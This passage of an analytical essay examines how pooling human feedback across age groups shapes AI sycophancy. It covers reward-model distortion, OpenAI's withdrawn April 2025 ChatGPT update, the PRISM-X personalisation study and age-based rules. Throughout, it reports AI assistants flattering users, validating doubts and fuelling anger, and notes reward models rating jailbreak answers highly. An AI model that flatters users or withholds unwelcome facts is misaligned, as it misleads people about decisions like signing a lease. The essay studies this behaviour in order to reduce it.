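The Pell Grant example depends on how strongly people feel. A paired choice shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much, so a mild preference among 60% of raters can outweigh a strong one among the other 40%. If affirmation slightly pleased younger raters but greatly annoyed older ones, merging their choices could lower average satisfaction even though the reward model correctly matched the majority's preference.

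Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average satisfaction from such choices, no matter how many are collected. Merging is harmless in some cases, such as when hidden context only adds random noise that is independent and similar for every answer. A real age difference in how much people want affirmation would not meet that condition, because it would affect affirming and challenging answers differently.

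People hesitate over close calls, which gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, allow for this by assuming that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that person's own scores. Standard training then fits one set of scores to everyone, which they describe as the tastes of a "mythical user".

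One way to measure the damage is to divide the highest average satisfaction any single assistant could achieve by what the trained one achieves. If people pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable satisfaction. Standard training guarantees even less, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model can make its worst case far worse.

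Ordinary cases may be much milder. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used real people's ratings of four coffees. When a method designed for mixed tastes gave everyone the same selection, the worst-served group could have been 28% more satisfied with its own best selection. With a method that took group membership into account, that figure was 8%. These percentages don't carry over to assistants, because people may differ in how much they disagree about coffee and about feedback.

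Siththaranjan and colleagues merged two sets of ratings of an assistant's answers from Anthropic's public dataset, in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25% for one trained on both.

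The two groups of raters in that experiment were given different instructions but, as far as anyone knows, did not differ in age. The experiment still shows that a real reward model can blend conflicting ratings into a compromise that neither group was asked to favor.

The same researchers trained reward models to detect such conflicts by predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the answer accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the merged data. A developer could use this method to find requests on which raters disagree about affirmation without knowing anyone's age, but would need to ask the raters about themselves to learn whether the disagreement was related to age.

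### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The withdrawn ChatGPT update shows what can happen when user approval gains influence over training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

These weights work much like the shares of young and old raters in a pool. OpenAI did not publish its weights, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the main signal scores a challenging answer 0.2 points higher than an affirming one, while users' clicks score the affirming answer 0.6 points higher. If clicks make up 10% of the total weight, the combined gap (affirming minus challenging) is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.12, and training reduces affirmation. At 40%, the gap is +0.12, and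 training increases it.

The update went out on April 24 and 25. It combined the signal from users' clicks with changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. The company's other tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of those results, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, it had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's hidden instructions, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

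The episode is limited evidence about the effect of ratings. OpenAI believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, but it made several changes at once and did not report a test that isolated the feedback. It also gave no breakdown by age, either of the people who gave feedback or of those who tried the model before release. If the update pleased one age group and irritated a smaller one, the average approval that the company relied on when it decided to go ahead would not have shown the difference.

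In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could reduce sycophancy even if the same people supply the ratings, because someone who enjoys hearing that his candle shop will thrive may be less satisfied with that answer if he later struggles to pay the rent. OpenAI also acknowledged that no single default personality could suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

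## Alternatives to a single pool

In a test with 530 people, participants liked an assistant trained on their own ratings only slightly more than one trained on everyone's. Both were more sycophantic than versions without this extra training. A developer could instead change how much each age group's ratings count, let users choose how blunt an assistant is, or set rules by age. No one yet knows whether any of these would suit older and younger people equally well.

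### Changing whose ratings count

A developer who knows the raters' ages can keep a single pool and weight the ratings by age. Suppose 5% of raters are 65 or over, compared with about 11% of users. Counting each older person's rating 2.2 times (11 ÷ 5) and each younger person's 0.94 times (89 ÷ 95) makes the pool match the users' age mix. If younger raters again pick the affirming reply to the candle plan 65% of the time and older raters pick it 40% of the time, the same training as before would produce 88% affirming answers instead of 91%.

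Weighting both groups equally would lower the figure to 60%, but in a pool of 1,000 people, 50 older raters would then carry half the weight. Each would count as much as 19 younger raters, and the pool would be only about as informative as 190 equally weighted people. A few unusual 70-year-olds could sway the result. Weighting also can't help if a group is missing altogether. For example, none of the InstructGPT contractors who gave their age were over 65.

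Reweighting changes how much each group counts, but a majority can still outvote a minority. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this by learning a separate reward model for each group and training the assistant to raise the average score of whichever group is worst off. In the candle example, younger raters' choices imply that they value the affirming answer 0.62 points above the challenging one, while older raters value the challenging one 0.41 points above the affirming one. If we score each group's less-liked answer as zero and ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, an assistant that affirms a share x of the time gives the younger group 0.62x points on average and the older group 0.41(1 − x). The lower of these averages is highest when the two are equal, at an x of about 40%. This result doesn't depend on group size, so older people get the same protection whether they are a tenth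 of the raters or nine tenths.

The weakness of this method is that the developer has to choose where zero falls on each group's scale. Paired choices show only the gap between a group's scores for two answers, so they can't show whether one group is worse off than another. If the developer set all the older group's scores one point lower, that group would always be the worst off and the assistant would learn to challenge everyone every time, even though nobody had chosen differently. Careless rating can also distort the result. If older raters made more mistakes and the gap between their scores shrank from 0.41 to 0.20, they would look harder to please, and the assistant would affirm only 24% of the time to compensate.

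Neither method corrects for flattery that every group likes. If 60% of younger raters and 55% of older raters favour the affirming answer, protecting the worse-off group still means giving the affirming answer.

### Learning each person's taste

Researchers have mostly tested personalised training on users simulated by language models. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues used real people. In September 2025 they recruited 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated answers for the PRISM dataset about two years earlier. The 530 participants were born in 52 countries and lived in 32.

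Each person talked to four versions of an assistant side by side, without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model, Meta's small open Llama 3.1 8B as released. The second was the same model after preference fine-tuning on everyone's PRISM ratings, with no record of who gave them. The third was trained on the same ratings and on who gave each one. The fourth had no extra training, only a written description of the user in its hidden instructions.

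The third version puts ten lists of numbers, learned during training, in front of every request, where the model would otherwise read words. Each person's set is a blend of ten shared patterns, and training adjusts the blend until the model's answers fit that person's ratings. Someone who kept choosing frank answers should end up with a different blend from someone who kept choosing gentle ones, whatever their ages. Half of the training objective uses a generic blend, which the model can use for people whose ratings it hasn't seen. PRISM has only about 45 scores per person, so there wasn't much data to learn from.

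Participants held four conversations, one each about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. They picked the best opening answer, chatted for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated the versions and said how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription. The table shows ratings out of 100 as differences from the generic model's rating.

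| | Best opening answer | Rating | Rating, adjusted for length | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.78 | +3.26 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.33 | +2.54 | +$0.33 |
| Generic model | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generic model with user details | 17.7% | −3.61 | −1.96 | −$0.22 |

Most of the benefit came from training on people's ratings at all, whether pooled or personalised. Personalised training beat pooled training by 1.46 points, a statistically significant difference, but there was no significant difference in how often people ranked each one first. In direct comparisons, the personalised version won 51% of the time. Adjusting for length cuts its lead to 0.72 points, about the size of the standard error on the original figure.

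Kirk and colleagues expected that pooling ratings from people who want contradictory things might serve each of them worse, but they found little sign of this. One reason may be that people's requests reveal part of their taste, which a pooled model can learn without knowing who they are. Another may be that 45 scores are too few to learn a person's taste, and a company with years of someone's clicks might do better.

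The extra training also changed the assistant's manner. An automatic grader scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for several traits. Compared with the two versions that had no extra training, the pooled and personalised versions together scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on acting like a friend rather than a tool, and 0.46 higher on giving specific answers. They also wrote about 300 more characters per conversation.

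People rewarded all of this, though not equally. With the other traits and length held constant, one extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, while one extra point of specificity went with 4.88. Multiplying each trait's increase by the rating difference that went with it gives a rough estimate of its contribution. Sycophancy contributes 0.50 × 2.25, or about 1.1 points, specificity 2.2 and length 1.9. The trained versions led the untrained ones by about 6.9 points, so added sycophancy would account for roughly a sixth of that lead. These are correlations, and an agreeable conversation may be one in which the user was right. If they reflect cause and effect, a developer could remove the extra sycophancy and keep most of the gain.

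Conversations with the two trained versions also showed some sign of a feedback loop. When users gushed or agreed more, the assistant's reply tended to be more sycophantic, and after a sycophantic reply, the user's next message tended to be slightly more agreeable.

Kirk and colleagues do not report these results by age, but their released data link each judgement to the participant's profile. Of the 530 participants, 140 were 55 or over, but only 44 were 65 or over. Comparing the lead of personalised over pooled training between those 140 and everyone else would give a margin of error of about 3 points, twice the size of the lead itself. It would be more useful to compare how strongly the two groups reward sycophancy, a question few existing datasets could answer as directly. The margin would be about 1 point against an average reward of 2.25, so the data could show whether people 55 or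 over reward sycophancy half as much as younger people do.

### Describing the user to the model

Of the four versions, the one with user details is closest to what a developer would build to adapt feedback by age, because those details included age. Some participants got a version with only basic facts about them, such as age, gender and employment. Others got one that also had their own description of an ideal AI and a GPT-4o summary of their past choices. The extra information made no significant difference to ratings.

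People liked both less than the same sort of model without a description, largely because both gave shorter opening answers and people favour longer ones. Those answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the trained ones. After answer length was adjusted for, people were no less likely to pick the version given a description of the user as the best, but they still rated it about 2 points lower. All of these were small or mid-sized open models with simple instructions. Kirk and colleagues expect the approach to work better in the leading commercial models.

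A developer short of older raters might have a model imitate them. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this kind of imitation by having 23 open models judge how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. They compared each model's spread of answers with that of real raters, first without giving the model a profile and then with one such as "a woman" or "aged 60 to 69".

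Without a profile, the models matched white and college-educated raters best, but the ages they matched best varied by model. Adding a profile hardly changed the average match for models trained to follow instructions, because it moved the models closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, most of all on offensiveness.

One of their examples shows how giving a model a demographic profile can hide disagreement within a group. Four women had rated a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one put it in the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, a large Llama model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which only half of the women had chosen. A model told to answer as a 70-year-old could hide disagreement among older people in the same way, and the profiles in this study stopped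 at 69.

Adding more detail to the profile doesn't solve this. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested five smaller models with every combination of the available facts about raters. Agreement with real people was generally best with one to three facts and worse with the full set. Telling the models a rater's age raised one model's accuracy at labelling emotions by 12.9 percentage points and another's by 3.8, but two others did worse with any profile. On offensiveness, most of the models did worse when told the rater's age.

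Neither study had models choose between an affirming and a challenging answer, so they provide no direct evidence about feedback. *PRISM-X* comes closer. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it repeat the whole experiment in that person's place. Overall, it ranked the four versions in the same order as the humans had, but it predicted individual preferences poorly. It named the person's favourite 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and 40.1% of the time when it could read the person's real conversations. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

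The simulated users were also more sycophantic towards the assistant than real people, averaging 3.41 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.18. A developer who tested blunt feedback on them would find them far more accepting of it than real people.

### Letting people choose

Asking people what they want avoids guessing from their age. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated six ways of personalising an assistant on usefulness, comfort and how much control they gave the user. Methods that rely on people's instructions or their ratings of answers averaged 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that use information about people, such as their chat history, psychological traits or facial expressions. Using basic facts such as age and gender scored about 61, so most people did not object strongly to it, but they preferred to be asked.

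People's stated wishes also seem fairly stable. When participants reread what they had written about their ideal AI two years earlier, 92% said it still held, even though the share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Seeing their old answer may have made them more likely to agree with it. Nearly half edited the text when invited to, mostly in small ways.

Deciding what the choice should control is harder. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says its models may adapt their tone and style to the conversation without being told. Truthfulness and objectivity are also defaults that a user can change, but only with an explicit instruction, so that the user can see the shift. Under such a rule, an assistant could match the candle man's breezy style, but it shouldn't stop mentioning the rent because he seems to be in a good mood.

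This line is sensible in principle, but models may not keep to it. A setting labelled "friendly" could make a model agree more without users noticing, as with the warmer models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document.

Settings also depend on people knowing what they need. A beginner may choose encouragement because he can't foresee the mistakes he is about to make. He may also choose bluntness when he is calm and regret it after a bad review. Separate settings for each subject would help, since the same person might want every flaw in a spreadsheet pointed out but some kindness about a divorce. However, few people will fill in a long form before asking a question, and anyone who never changes the settings will get the default. If older people change feedback settings less often, which nobody seems to have measured,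 they would more often be left with a default shaped mostly by younger raters.

### Rules by age

Companies already treat users under 18 differently. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether each consumer ChatGPT account belonged to someone under 18 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). Its stated aims, in *Our approach to age prediction*, are to protect teenagers and to "treat adults like adults". The signals it uses include the account's age, when the person is usually active, how they use the account over time and any age they have stated (Help Net Security, *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*).

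ChatGPT limits what it shows to accounts that appear to belong to minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* lists restrictions on content including graphic violence, sexual roleplay, depictions of self-harm and material on extreme beauty standards. None of these concerns how readily the assistant agrees with a teenager. The Model Spec also has principles for users under 18, which OpenAI describes as safeguards on top of the ordinary rules.

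The age estimate can be wrong, and it can change. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an updated prediction may move an adult's account into the teenage version, and that the owner can move it back by verifying their age. Even a good predictor will misplace many adults if teenagers are a small share of users. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and the system correctly flags 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 900 adults. Those 45 adults would make up a third of all flagged accounts.

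Mistakes about a user's age are fairly easy to correct when they affect only content limits. OpenAI emails the user, and an adult will notice anyway if ChatGPT suddenly refuses to help with a violent novel. Mistakes would be much harder to spot if an assistant used age to decide how candid to be. If it softened its criticism for people it took to be over 65, a 50-year-old whose quiet habits made them seem older might get gentler feedback for years and never learn which faults the assistant had left out.

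A rule for minors also has a basis in law and custom that a rule for older adults lacks. Many countries set the age of adulthood at 18, and adults routinely make decisions for children, but no comparable line separates a 64-year-old from a 66-year-old. There is a case for assistants being more candid with teenagers, since a 13-year-old may have nobody else to tell him that dropping out of school is a bad idea. That case doesn't depend on whether teenagers like flattery more than adults do, which the experiments on adults can't show.

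### One standard of candour

A developer could also require the same honesty for everyone and vary only the delivery. If the candle man asks for an opinion, for example, the assistant might always have to mention the $1,100 monthly loss. It could state the loss in one sentence, describe what is good about his designs first, or ask whether he has compared his profit with the rent and then work through the numbers with him. A 27-year-old and a 66-year-old might prefer different versions, but both would learn about the loss before signing the lease.

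This option would meet the older Shanghai employees' greater wish for tact. Their liking for favourable reviews is harder to satisfy, because an honest assistant can't review bad work favourably.

To maintain the standard, the developer needs something in training that ratings can't outweigh. This could be the agreement penalty, or a written rule backed by tests that check whether the assistant still points out planted errors when the user is old, young, cheerful or upset. These tests don't require ratings broken down by age. The developer could send the same flawed plan, changing only the user's stated age, and count how often the assistant mentions the flaw.

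A standard for facts is less useful for questions of judgement, such as whether the man should quit his job. Requiring a challenge every time would replace automatic agreement with automatic criticism, as happened with Cheng and colleagues' fault-finding assistant. A more modest rule would have the assistant raise the considerations he has left out and let him decide. Even that may lower approval somewhat, as seems to have happened with Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first assistant.

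### Giving people what they like, or what helps them

Some people would object to a fixed standard because they think adults are entitled to decide what sort of feedback they want. In their view, a company that overrides that choice imposes its own idea of a good life on hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI makes the related argument that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But it also lists avoiding sycophancy among its defaults, so it doesn't think respecting users means giving them whatever they rate highly.

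Critics of training on approval reply that people rate advice in seconds, before they see its consequences. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation left people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. People also can't mark an answer down for leaving out something they never learn about. Kirk and colleagues ask of models that people prefer, "preferred over what time horizon?"

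Defenders of preference reply that feeling in the right does no harm to someone who is in the right, and that the comparison in those experiments was with an assistant built to find fault. People may also know what they are getting. In Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, they valued affirmation as emotional support and did not mistake it for better advice. Someone who wants comfort after a miserable day isn't making an error that a company needs to correct. Waiting doesn't settle the matter either, since people in the three-week study kept rating the affirming assistant as more helpful.

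That defence works only if people do know. Most of the students who repaired programs with both an agreeable chatbot and one that corrected them did not notice the difference, so they can't have chosen agreement over good advice. A request for encouragement therefore deserves more deference than a pattern of clicks. The candle man has made a choice if he writes "I know the numbers are bad, just cheer me on", but if he only tends to give compliments a thumbs-up, he may not know how they are harming him.

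The second disagreement is over whether to use age at all. People who favour using it can point out that ignoring age isn't neutral. If most raters are young, a single default already fits young people, and a 75-year-old gets what those raters liked. Teachers and doctors adjust how they speak to people of different ages, and few people find that insulting.

Opponents reply that a group's average is a poor guide to what any one person wants. Suppose 45% of older people and 60% of younger people prefer the affirming answer. Switching all older people from affirming to challenging answers would raise the share who get the kind they prefer from 45% to 55%, but the other 45% would now get the kind they like less because of other people their age. Orlikowski and colleagues' work on predicting ratings suggests that a short record of each person's own choices would be a better guide.

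A first guess based on age would affect what the assistant learns about someone, even if, as supporters might propose, the assistant dropped the guess as it got to know them. If it starts by softening its criticism for a 70-year-old, she will be choosing among soft answers, and her ratings may never show that she would have preferred a frank one. A developer who started from age would still have to show everyone some frank answers, so it would be simpler to skip the guess and ask each person what they prefer.

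An answer that is too gentle can also do more harm than one that is too blunt. An older person who gets a blunter answer than she wanted may be annoyed, but she can ask for a kinder one. If the assistant spares the candle man's feelings because he is 66, he may sign the lease without hearing about the loss.
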